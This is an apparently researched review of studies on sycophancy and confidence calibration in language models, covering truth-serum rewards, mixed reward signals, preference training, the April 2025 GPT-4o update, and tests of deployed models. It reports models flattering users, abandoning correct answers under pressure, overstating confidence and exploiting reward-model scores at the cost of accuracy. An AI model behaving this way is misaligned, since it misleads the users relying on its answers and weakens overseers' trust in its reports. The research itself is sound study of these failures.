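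The method should discourage sycophancy because accurate predictions account for replies that merely follow the user, so the user's answer may be common without being more common than predicted. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that in a large enough group, a reply that follows the user scores lower on average than one that reports the model's own belief. They model each reply as a rational agent with a private opinion, and they don't prove that GRPO will reduce sycophancy. If the predictions don't yet account for sycophantic replies, those replies can score higher than ones that report the model's belief.

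They trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 800 questions and tested it on 100 others. Training reduced the share of answers that changed when the user's opinion was added from 23% to 4%. Accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%, while accuracy without pressure fell by two points, which was not statistically significant. Training the same model on the correct answers reduced changed answers to 5% and raised accuracy under pressure by 17 points, compared with 13 for the truth serum.

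Results for other models were weaker. The next table also covers a second test, in which the user pushed back over five turns.

| Model | Change in share of answers that flipped | Extra turns before the model gave way |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | −19.0 points | +0.79 |
| Phi-3 mini | −9.2 points | +1.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.7 points | +0.28 |
| Qwen3 4B | +2.0 points | +0.18 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +3.0 points | +0.62 |

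Only the first of the changes in flipped answers was statistically significant, but SmolLM3, Phi-3 and Gemma improved significantly on the five-turn test. Qwen3 had less room to improve because only 10% of its answers flipped at the start. For the Phi-3 result on flips, the researchers used the correct answers to choose a version of the model from before it collapsed and began ignoring the user's opinion entirely.

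It's also unclear why the method worked on SmolLM3. Training on the prediction score alone, which doesn't depend on whether the answer is honest, still reduced flips by 14 points. Training on the information score alone made the model collapse onto a single answer. Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, a variant that rewards honesty even in small groups, failed to reduce sycophancy, while another variant with weaker guarantees succeeded. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that the bonus for rare answers is what matters, but they ran each experiment only once and say that noisier rewards could also explain the failures.

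The truth serum also takes a lot of computation. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples with known answers cut flips to 1% with about one-eightieth as much. The truth serum therefore makes most sense when nobody has reliable answers to train on.

### Errors that models share

Even a perfect reward for honesty wouldn't correct a false belief. If every participant learned from the same outdated handbook that a dose is safe, "safe" is everyone's honest answer, and each answer helps predict the others. The problem is especially clear in the sycophancy experiment, where all 64 replies come from one model. Mytsyk and colleagues note that if a model's beliefs are wrong, their reward would preserve the error.

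When other models share an error, a model with the correct answer can also score higher by repeating the error than by answering honestly. Suppose an expert gives a 50% chance that another participant will say "safe", and changes this to 80% after reading "safe" or 20% after reading "dangerous". A model with correct information that the dose is dangerous, and that 90% of its peers will call it safe, has an expected score of 0.33 for answering "safe" and −0.78 for answering "dangerous". The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that a participant's only private information is its own answer. Miller and colleagues had already described the problem using the example of "Yes Men", employees who have their own opinion but can also guess what the boss thinks. In that setting, no scoring rule can reliably extract the employee's own opinion.

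Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)* measures how often pairs of models give the same answer when both are wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, were both wrong on about 22% of the test questions and gave the same answer on 99.87% of those. More accurate models had more errors in common, so replacing weak models with better ones may make their answers less independent.

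Qiu and colleagues tested whether their method only rewards similarity to the majority. They used equal numbers of honest and deceptive versions of three models from different companies, and weaker experts still detected deception better than stronger ones. They found the same trend with the model that Wen and colleagues had trained on human approval, which made misleading arguments because of that training, without being told to deceive. These tests address similar wording and deliberate deception, but not a mistake that all the participants believe.

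In Qiu and colleagues' collusion tests with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored lower than honest ones when one participant was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. In all these groups, a participant would on average have scored higher by answering honestly while the others kept their answers. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems consider only one participant deviating at a time.

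When all 64 replies agree and all predict that agreement, the truth serum scores every reply zero. GRPO then gets no training signal, so the truth serum doesn't push the model away from agreement. It can even reward movement toward agreement, because an answer that is spreading through the group is more common than predicted until the predictions catch up. Mytsyk and colleagues saw two runs end in unanimous, predicted agreement.

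Apparently no outside group has yet repeated either 2026 experiment, but research on related methods shows when comparing answers can help. *LLMs as a Jury (2026)* uses agreement between different models to choose among 12 answers from one strong model. On one benchmark, this selected a correct answer for 56.7% of problems, compared with 36.7% for the strong model's own most common answer. The gain depended on the models making different errors, and voting couldn't correct the errors they shared. Mytsyk and colleagues cite Goel (2023), which found that surprisingly likely answers were more truthful on TruthfulQA, and a 2026 paper by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, in which polling models gave no consistent gain in accuracy and could amplify shared misconceptions. Letting models discuss a question first may not help, since in *Network Topology Does Not Matter (2026)* some groups of small models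 became confident in false claims after doing so.

Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing an expert by testing several on a small set of questions with known answers. Developers therefore still need some known answers. An expert that does well on those questions may also do worse on the rest, where the participants could share errors that don't appear in the small set.

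## Experiments that mix the signals

A program can check whether a reply names the right drug dose, but not whether the explanation is clear or covers what the patient needs to know. Developers therefore often combine answer checking with a reward model trained on preferences. That model's biases can then affect a reward that would otherwise favor honest confidence, and the harm depends on how developers combine the two signals.

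### Small bonuses for confidence and agreement

Take the reward of correctness minus the Brier score, which is highest on average when the stated probability q equals the true chance p that the answer is right. Suppose a reward model adds a bonus of λ × q for confident replies. The expected reward becomes

p² − (q − p)² + λq,

which is highest at q = p + λ/2. With λ = 0.2, an honest 70% turns into 80%, and every answer that is at least 90% likely to be right gets 100%. The bonus pays the same for each added point of confidence, while the Brier penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, so the first few points cost almost nothing.

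A bonus for agreement works differently. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the user favors the one the model considers less likely. If the model has confidence c in its own answer, giving that answer with honest confidence earns c² on average. Giving the user's answer earns (1 − c)² on average, plus a bonus μ for agreeing. The two squares differ by 2c − 1, so the model gives the user's answer whenever c is below (1 + μ)/2, which is 60% when μ = 0.2.

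A model can report its confidence honestly while giving an answer it considers probably wrong. A model that is 55% sure of its own answer would endorse the user's answer and state 45% confidence in it. Such a model would be perfectly calibrated, so its ECE wouldn't reveal the problem. The Brier score doesn't discourage this behavior, because it leaves the difference in reward between the two answers unchanged. With a reward for correctness alone, the answers earn c and 1 − c, which differ by 2c − 1, the same as with the Brier score included.

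Mild preferences can produce bonuses of this size. The next table applies when the preference score keeps its Bradley-Terry scale and has a weight of 1 in the reward. For the confidence bonus, the first column refers to a choice between a reply with a stated confidence of 100% and the same reply with a stated confidence of 0%.

| How often raters prefer the confident or agreeing reply | Bonus (λ or μ) | Points added to stated confidence | Model gives way when its confidence is below |
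|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 0.10 | 5 | 55% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 10 | 60% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 20 | 70% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 42 | 92% |

These figures leave out the KL penalty.

A linear confidence bonus is fairly easy to correct afterward because it raises every report below the cap by the same amount, but the bonus in a real reward model needn't be linear. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) derive a more general result: a small bonus shifts the report by about the bonus's slope divided by twice the weight on the Brier score. If the bonus has a threshold, the report jumps. Suppose a reward model gives 0.05 points to any reply that states at least 90%. Raising an honest 70% to 90% loses 0.2² = 0.04 points on the Brier score, so the model gains 0.01 points overall. It would state 90% for every answer with a true chance between about 68% and 90%, and users could no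 longer tell these answers apart. By the paper's bound, about 600 answers are enough to detect a 10-point exaggeration with error rates of at most 5%.

Lovén and colleagues tested the threshold version by selecting answers, without training a model. They had Qwen2.5-7B write 32 answers to each of 100 questions, then picked one using a formula that combined its Brier score with a bonus for confidence above a threshold. When the bonus had four times the weight of the Brier score, the picked answers' Brier score was 41% worse than without the bonus. With the threshold at 70%, about 66% of the answers picked for hard questions had a confidence between 70% and 80%, compared with 19% when the model wrote only one answer.

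The formula used labels for which answers were right, and it took confidence from token probabilities. An earlier attempt using written confidence failed because 93% of the selected replies gave 100% and the rest gave 95%. The experiment therefore confirms the arithmetic of the reward but doesn't show how much training would change a model's written confidence.

### Weighted sums and separate normalization

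The simplest way to mix rewards is to add them with fixed weights. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show that GRPO loses information when rewards are added this way. Suppose a group has two replies and two yes-or-no rewards, and one reply earns neither. GRPO assigns the same pair of advantages whether the other reply earns one reward or both, because it divides by the standard deviation of the totals. GDPO normalizes each reward separately within the group before adding them, so a reply that earns both rewards gets twice the advantage it would get for earning one.

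In a test on calling software tools, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and formatted 80.7% of its replies correctly, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. Leaving out the division may have protected RLCR's accuracy in other experiments, but here it gave 29.3% accuracy and no correctly formatted replies, so it isn't a general remedy for mixed rewards.

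Normalizing each reward separately can rank a wrong reply above a right one when one of the rewards is a preference score. Suppose four of eight replies are right, so normalized correctness is +1 for each right reply and −1 for each wrong one. Six replies have a preference score of 0.59, one right reply has 0.58 and one wrong reply has 0.60. Normalization turns these trivial differences into −2 for the right reply and +2 for the wrong one. The wrong reply ends up with a total advantage of +1 and the right one with −1. A plain sum of the raw rewards would have kept the right reply ahead.

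Changing the reward weights may not change what the model learns first. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on math problems, with one reward for a right answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn. Cutting its weight from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit, and only a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect.

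Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong replies rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The experiments included no preference model, but sounding certain or agreeing with the user may also be easier to learn than solving a problem. If so, giving the preference score a small weight might not limit its influence.

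The same condition would reduce the two biases derived above without removing them. If the confidence bonus counts only for right answers, the best report is p(1 + λ/2), so with λ = 0.2 an honest 70% becomes 77% instead of 80%. If the agreement bonus counts only for right answers, the model abandons its own answer when its confidence in that answer is below (1 + μ)/(2 + μ), which is about 55% instead of 60% when μ = 0.2.

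### Correctness first, preference second

*G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) avoids weights by giving correctness strict priority. The model writes eight answers to each question. A program marks each answer right or wrong, and a process reward model scores each one by judging its reasoning steps. G3PO ranks every right answer above every wrong one and uses the score only to order answers with the same mark. Answers that tie on both share their average rank. G3PO then converts the ranks into evenly spaced advantages, from +2 for the top answer to −2 for the bottom one.

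In an example with six answers, the answer with the highest process score is wrong. G3PO gives it an advantage of −0.4, while ranking by the process score alone would give it +2.

The experiments used 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on three tasks. In the first, the model reads a report of a clinical trial and judges how likely it is that flaws in the trial distorted the results. In the other two, it answers medical multiple-choice questions and solves math problems. The correctness-only runs used GRPO, and the preference-only runs used GOPO, an existing method that converts the ranks of preference scores into advantages.

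| Task (average accuracy) | Before training | Correctness only | Preference only | G3PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias in trials | 35.0% | 57.7% | 54.7% | 59.5% |
| Medical questions | 60.0% | 62.7% | no usable result | 65.2% |
| Math | 28.0% | 37.4% | 37.1% | 42.1% |

Pronesti and colleagues also tested the medical models on 2,242 open-ended questions, and Claude Opus 5 graded each answer against a list of criteria. G3PO met 48.1% of the weighted criteria, compared with 45.4% for correctness-only training and 19.1% for preference-only training.

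For math, they compared G3PO with other ways of combining the same two signals:

| Combination | Average math accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 20% correctness | 36.0% |
| Weighted sum, 50% correctness | 37.5% |
| Weighted sum, 80% correctness | 39.5% |
| GDPO | 37.6% |
| G3PO | 42.1% |

They conclude that the gain comes from the strict priority of correctness. But if process scores lie between 0 and 1, as the published averages suggest, the weighted sum that gives correctness 80% of the weight already has that priority. A right answer scores at least 0.8 and a wrong one at most 0.2, so both methods rank the answers in the same order. G3PO's 2.6-point lead over that sum must then come from the size of the advantages or from chance, since each math result comes from a single run.

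The size of the advantages does differ. In a weighted sum, two right answers with nearly equal process scores get nearly equal advantages, whereas G3PO puts a full step between them. G3PO may therefore do better partly because it gives the preference signal more influence among equally correct answers.

That influence also has a drawback. When training on math lasted three times as long, G3PO's average process score rose from 0.64 to 0.77 and its answers grew from 395 to 740 tokens, but accuracy slipped from 78.1% to 77.6%. With GRPO on the summed rewards, the process score rose from 0.65 to 0.91 and accuracy fell further, from 76.4% to 74.8%. Strict priority limited the loss of accuracy but did not stop the model from exploiting the score.

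G3PO also depends entirely on the program that checks the answers. If the program rejects a correct answer, that answer ranks below every accepted one, however good its reasoning. In a weighted sum, a high process score could partly offset the mistake.

### Confidence among equally correct answers

Pronesti and colleagues measured neither calibration nor sycophancy. Their process reward models judge reasoning steps, and the medical one builds on clinical guidelines, so its biases may differ from those of a reward model trained on votes for chatbot answers. The ranking rule would still pass on any bias toward confidence that a reward model had.

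Suppose the tie-breaking score depends only on whether a reply sounds certain, with certain replies scoring higher. Of eight replies, four are right and four are wrong, and in each set two sound certain and two hedge. G3PO then assigns these advantages:

| Reply | Advantage |
|---|---|
| Right and certain | +1.71 |
| Right and hedged | +0.57 |
| Wrong and certain | −0.57 |
| Wrong and hedged | −1.71 |

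Sounding certain adds 1.14 to the advantage whether the answer is right or wrong. A proper scoring rule would reward certainty in right answers and doubt in wrong ones.

The effect is strongest when all eight replies are right or all are wrong, because then only the tie-break distinguishes them. If half of them sound certain, each of those gets +1.14 and each hedged reply gets −1.14. Such a group would not change the model under correctness-only GRPO, but the tie-break trains the model to sound more certain, even on questions it always gets wrong.

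Replacing the tie-break with the Brier score would favor wrong answers that express more doubt over those that express less. But ranks discard the margins between scores, so training would still reward exaggeration, as it does with pairs made from Brier scores.

Ranking replies by correctness first, and using the preference score only to break ties, gives better protection against sycophancy. On the two-option question, the right answer always ranks above the wrong one, so the model does best by giving the answer it considers more likely to be correct, however strongly the preference score favors agreement. This protection covers only what the program checks. A reply could choose the right option but endorse the user's other mistakes in its explanation, and the tie-break might reward it for that.

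### Separate prompts and successive stages

Published pipelines mostly avoid adding a preference score to a correctness reward for the same answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes a recipe that applies DPO first and then verifiable rewards, which give 10 points for a right answer and none for a wrong one. The verifiable stage used roughly 30,000 prompts by the paper's count, not the 10,000 in Lambert's summary. In a trial on grade-school math, adding a reward model's score to the verifiable reward gave worse results than the verifiable reward alone and made the average over all benchmarks noisier.

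The final stage improved the skills it targeted but not truthfulness. In the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the score on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell from 56.1 to 55.0. In the 70-billion-parameter model, GSM8K accuracy stayed at 93.5% and the TruthfulQA score fell from 67.9 to 67.6.

Several later models follow the same order. *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025) describes DPO on about 200,000 pairs, whose winners were chosen by a 72-billion-parameter model, followed by GRPO on 10,000 mostly mathematical prompts. *Olmo 3* (2025) keeps the order but widens the last stage to cover math, code and precise instructions, where a program can check the answers, as well as general chat, where it can't. DeepSeek's R1 reversed the usual order by training on checkable answers before preferences.

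Using different rewards for different prompts keeps the bonuses λ and μ out of the reward on checkable questions. But the same model learns from both kinds of prompt, so a confident or agreeable manner rewarded in chat could carry over to factual answers.

Preference training can leave effects that a later stage doesn't undo. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through its training. The model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This is likely because checking answers discourages sycophantic agreement only when the prompt includes a user's mistaken claim, and math and coding prompts seldom do.

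For half of the DPO pairs, the developers took the chosen answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version, without judging the individual answers. Training on these pairs alone produced more sycophantic agreement than training on the other half, in which a GPT model had judged the answers. Raters' preference for agreement therefore can't be the whole explanation for sycophancy after preference training.

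Some developers do add the signals directly. *FLOORA* (2026), which presents a model for architectural layouts, combines a reward model's score with several checks in one GRPO reward. The score has no fixed limits, unlike the checks, so the developers first normalize it to make the numbers comparable. The paper notes that this changes the scale of the preferences. Halving that scale would halve both λ and μ, so normalization also affects how much the model gains from exaggerating or agreeing.

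### Subtracting an agreement signal

If a reward model favors agreement, developers can try to measure the agreement and subtract it. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a simple classifier on a reward model's internal activations, using examples labeled as sycophantic or not. They then subtracted the classifier's output, multiplied by a constant, from the reward. They chose the constant so that the penalty typically varied three-quarters as much as the original reward across 32 replies about the same poem.

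Papadatos and Freedman used prompts requesting feedback on 300 poems, in which the user claimed to like the poem, claimed to dislike it, or gave no opinion. GPT-4 judged which feedback was most positive. They measured how much more often the feedback became more positive when the user claimed to like the poem than when the user claimed to dislike it. They chose the feedback by best-of-N selection from up to 32 replies. As the number of replies grew, this difference increased with the original reward but decreased with the penalty.

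The experiment shows that a classifier can find a usable sycophancy signal inside a reward model, but not that the signal would stay usable during reinforcement learning, when a model could learn flattery that the classifier misses. Opinions about poems also have no correct answers, so the result is weak evidence about false beliefs. Papadatos and Freedman warn that such classifiers can be brittle, and they leave possible harm to performance for later work. Apparently nobody has yet published a run that trains a language model against such a penalty.

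The penalty can be too small or too large. If it cancels the agreement bonus exactly, the two-option model gives whichever answer it considers more likely. If it exceeds the bonus by 0.2, the model rejects the user's answer unless it is more than 60% sure that the user is right, so it contradicts some users it believes are probably right. The penalty derived by Shapira and colleagues avoids this by applying only to false beliefs, which developers must first identify. Fein and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they tried to remove agreement from reward models.

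*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) studies preference training with a different added signal, a lie detector that helps decide which answers need closer checking.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained models with different weights on the preference score and measured both calibration and sycophancy. Lovén and colleagues varied the weight of a confidence bonus, but only to select among finished answers. Pronesti and colleagues trained with three weightings and reported accuracy. Sahoo rewarded agreement and certainty together, but used one weighting and gave no reward for correctness. He also proposes a hard limit on ECE during training but has not yet tested it.

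Such an experiment could test the predictions from the two derivations. With correctness minus the Brier score as the base reward, a linear confidence bonus should raise stated confidence by λ/2, unless that would take it above 100%. An agreement bonus should make the model defer to the user on questions where its confidence, measured without the user's opinion, is below (1 + μ)/2, while its ECE stays low. The experiment would need to vary the two bonuses separately, since a model trained with both could look miscalibrated because of the confidence bonus and sycophantic because of the agreement bonus.

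## Evidence from deployed models

Companies regularly release models trained on a mix of signals, and these models show what such mixes produce at full scale. But tracing a fault to one signal is harder than in a controlled experiment, because the company has usually changed other things too.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

The best-known evidence that post-training damages calibration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). They compare the probability GPT-4 gave to each answer on multiple-choice exam questions with how often that answer was right. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after post-training. OpenAI also credits post-training with better results on measures of factuality, so the answers improved while the token probabilities became less reliable.

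The low error before post-training is unsurprising because pretraining penalizes the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token, which is the logarithmic score applied to text. If 70% of texts continue with "yes" after a given passage, the model scores best by giving "yes" a probability of 70%.

One commenter in an online discussion of the plots objected that post-training changes what these probabilities mean. A model that must say yes or no will always give the more likely answer, so a probability near 100% reflects that choice rather than the model's confidence. The KL-penalized formula supports this objection. Suppose that before post-training, a model says "yes" 70% of the time to questions on which "yes" has a 70% chance of being right, and that a right answer earns one point. With β at 0.1, the formula's optimal model says "yes" 99% of the time. A plot of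 its token probabilities would show severe overconfidence, yet the model could still report 70% if asked how sure it was.

The objection weakens the plots as evidence of dishonesty, but the loss of calibration is still a problem for anyone who relies on token probabilities. The objection also doesn't show that stated confidence stayed calibrated. The same commenter thought that RLHF probably isn't a proper scoring rule for stated confidence either, because a learned reward makes poor quantitative trade-offs.

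Both plots describe the same pretrained model, so post-training as a whole must have caused the change, but they don't show whether preference comparisons in particular were responsible. In the example above, the reward came from an answer key, with no rater involved. The chat format may also contribute. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer from a user.

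Calibration can also differ greatly between model generations. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 answered US medical licensing questions, and the answers it gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale, which would be an effect separate from that of the reward.

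### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On April 27, OpenAI responded by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. It began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

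OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* first attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025, gave a fuller account. The update had combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

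OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but a hypothetical example shows how a modest change could have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 0.3 points above an agreeing reply, while user ratings score the agreeing reply 0.5 points higher. The next table applies the KL-penalized formula, with β = 0.1, to a model that previously agreed 30% of the time.

| Weight on user ratings | Reply favored by the total reward | Rate of agreement after training |
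|---|---|---|
| 0% | Correction, by 0.30 points | 2% |
| 30% | Correction, by 0.06 points | 19% |
| 45% | Agreement, by 0.06 points | 44% |

A user who gives a thumbs-up rates one reply without seeing another, so the rating isn't a preference comparison. The episode is therefore evidence about who supplies the label, not about the pairwise format. It fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about users who rate their own chats.

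OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy partly because they relied on judgments similar to those used in training. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like the update. If users reward agreement, such a test will favor a sycophantic model for the same reason that training did. Automated tests also looked good, but none of those OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the results from users were positive.

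Most of the changes OpenAI announced afterward concerned testing and release. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat problems such as hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. For training, it planned to refine its core techniques to steer models away from sycophancy, and to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction may be a better guide than an immediate thumbs-up, but it still measures approval, and a user who never discovers an error can stay satisfied with the answer.

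The timing leaves little doubt that the update caused the change in behavior, but it is less certain how much the new reward contributed. OpenAI called its account an early assessment, said each change in the update "may have played a part", and published no test that removed the changes one at a time.

Memory is a plausible second cause. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) tested models with two weeks of real context from 38 users. Adding a memory profile of the user was associated with a 45% increase in overly affirmative replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models also became more agreeable when the added context had nothing to do with the user. For Llama 4 Scout, the increase was 15%. Context can therefore increase a model's sycophancy without further training.

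### Similar accuracy, very different error rates

OpenAI published a clearer example of the choice between guessing and abstaining in September 2025. *Why language models hallucinate* illustrates the incentive to guess with figures from the GPT-5 system card, the testing and safety report released with the model. The figures show how two small reasoning models performed on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

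| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (older) | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini (newer) | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model answered two more questions per hundred correctly than the newer one, but it also answered 49 more incorrectly. Even a penalty of 0.05 points per wrong answer would put the newer model ahead. When the newer model answered, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for the older one.

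Even the newer model answered too often for most purposes. With one point for a right answer and a one-point penalty for a wrong one, it would score −4 per hundred questions, which is worse than the zero a model would score by never answering. With the ten-point penalty that suits the drug dose, it would score −238.

The contrast resembles the one that *TruthRL* produced by penalizing errors, but it doesn't show that OpenAI used such a penalty. The two models belong to different generations, and OpenAI doesn't attribute the difference to a particular reward. Example conversations can also teach a model to abstain, as can raters who reject invented facts. The comparison does show that a company can release a model that abstains on half of a difficult question set.

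### When errors are costly

A model that is cautious on one set of questions may not take into account how serious an error would be. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer would earn one point, an abstention zero, and a wrong answer a penalty between 0.1 and 100 points, and also asked how confident they were. The questions came from grade-school math, graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions.

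The models kept answering almost every question, even when the penalty made frequent abstention the best policy. Their stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty, which is correct because the penalty doesn't affect the chance that an answer is right. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then applied a simple rule that kept an answer only if the model's stated confidence was above the threshold implied by the penalty. The next table gives results for five of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above, where the threshold is at least 91%. Results are rescaled so that never answering scores 0 and getting everything wrong scores close to −1.

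| Model | Average stated confidence | ECE | Score, model decides | Score, rule decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.50 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 0.58 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 0.48 | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | 0.47 | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next, with reasoning | 94% | 0.82 | −0.79 | −0.37 |

GPT-5 nano is the clearest case. Its stated confidence averaged 51%, and its decisions matched the rule on only 19% of the questions.

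Wang and colleagues conclude that models often estimate their uncertainty well but fail to act on it. On this question set, the evidence supports only part of that conclusion, because the models also misjudged their chances of being correct. An ECE near 0.5 or above means their stated confidence was far from accurate. Part of the improvement would also come from any rule that made the models abstain more often, since abstaining at random on half the questions would halve these losses. All ten models still scored below zero under the rule, so they would have done better by never answering.

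This failure is what one would expect if training penalized wrong answers no more than abstentions. But the model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained with stated penalties barely adjusted to them either, so a model that doesn't adjust to a stated penalty may still have been trained with a reward that included one. The question type seems to matter too, since gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on half of SimpleQA without any stated penalty. It may be easier for a model to detect that it can't recall a fact than that a long calculation has gone wrong.

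Most of the ten models were small or inexpensive versions, and their developers have since released newer ones, so the exact scores are a limited guide to current products.

### Which kinds of sycophancy have faded

Many published findings about language models go out of date quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) took 50 widely cited findings and repeated the tests behind them on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained. Of the 50 findings, 44% had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had become stronger.

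Invented references have become much less common in some deployed models. In a 2023 study, 55% of the works that ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented any, though some other models still did. Hallucinations in niche subjects have lessened but not disappeared.

Six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception no longer hold, including the tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it. But models now tailor praise to the user's stated preference more strongly than in the original study. Models acting as judges also favor their own output more than before. This matters for training because developers often use models as raters, and a judge that favors its own style could pass that style on.

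The split may exist because developers can check whether a model kept a correct answer, but they have no answer key for praise of a poem, so the reward for it has to come from someone's preference. Targeted work on sycophancy after the GPT-4o episode could also produce this pattern, as could better knowledge of the facts. Queen and Zou's trends aren't enough to tell these causes apart.

A model that resists one challenge may still give way after repeated ones. *SPINE* (2026) put models under pressure for up to 25 turns and counted a collapse as sycophancy only if the model had first shown that it knew the correct position. Collapse rates rose with the number of turns for every model, partly because the rates are cumulative. Some models conceded temporarily and then returned to the correct position. Among the commercial models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 gave way least. Models held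 out better against unethical requests than against false assumptions. This might reflect safety training, but the models were also more likely to know the correct position on the unethical requests from the start.

A very small, informal test of GPT-6 in TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) showed a similar contrast. The model stuck to two facts through three challenges each. But when the presenter posed as one party to a quarrel and disputed its firm verdict against him, it softened the verdict, saying he was "only slightly" more at fault.

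The problem appears more consistently on questions of judgment. Cheng (2026) reports that eleven models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Rajtmajer (2026) presented seven models with the same Reddit posts either as someone else's account or as the user's own. The models consistently softened or withheld criticism when the post was presented as the user's own, and more so when the user seemed lonely or distressed. They often became noncommittal instead of agreeing outright. This test comes closer to measuring dishonesty than a factual test does, because it compares what a model tells the user with its own assessment of the same post. However, neither response is necessarily the model's real opinion, because the prompt's wording affects both.

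In a broader survey, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. They sent 60 standard requests for advice to 102 models from 17 companies. Each request mentioned which way the user was leaning on a decision, such as how to invest money. The average model was about as sycophantic as the chatbot in their main experiment, which was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. The lack of a general increase doesn't contradict Queen and Zou, because one-sided advice and tailored praise are different behaviors.

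Conlon and Schwardmann also found that when they instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, participants rated it less useful and less enjoyable. Current models may already be close to the level of agreement that users like best. If so, a reward based on users' ratings would keep sycophancy near that level, which could still be too high for accurate advice.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI wrote in its account of the GPT-4o update that the set of reward signals and their relative weights shape a model's behavior. Outside researchers rarely learn what the signals or weights are. Two released models may differ in size, pretraining data, example conversations, reward signals, system prompts and memory, and any of these could affect how a model expresses doubt.

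Companies often don't publish calibration results either. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration. The review was illustrative, not a complete survey, but it suggests that the before-and-after comparison in the GPT-4 report didn't become standard practice.

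Models can also change after researchers have tested them. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to delusional users, tested the same API twice, two months apart, and found that its behavior had completely reversed. So a result reported under a product name may describe a model that the company has already replaced. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers systematically identify such threats to their conclusions and justify their choice of models.

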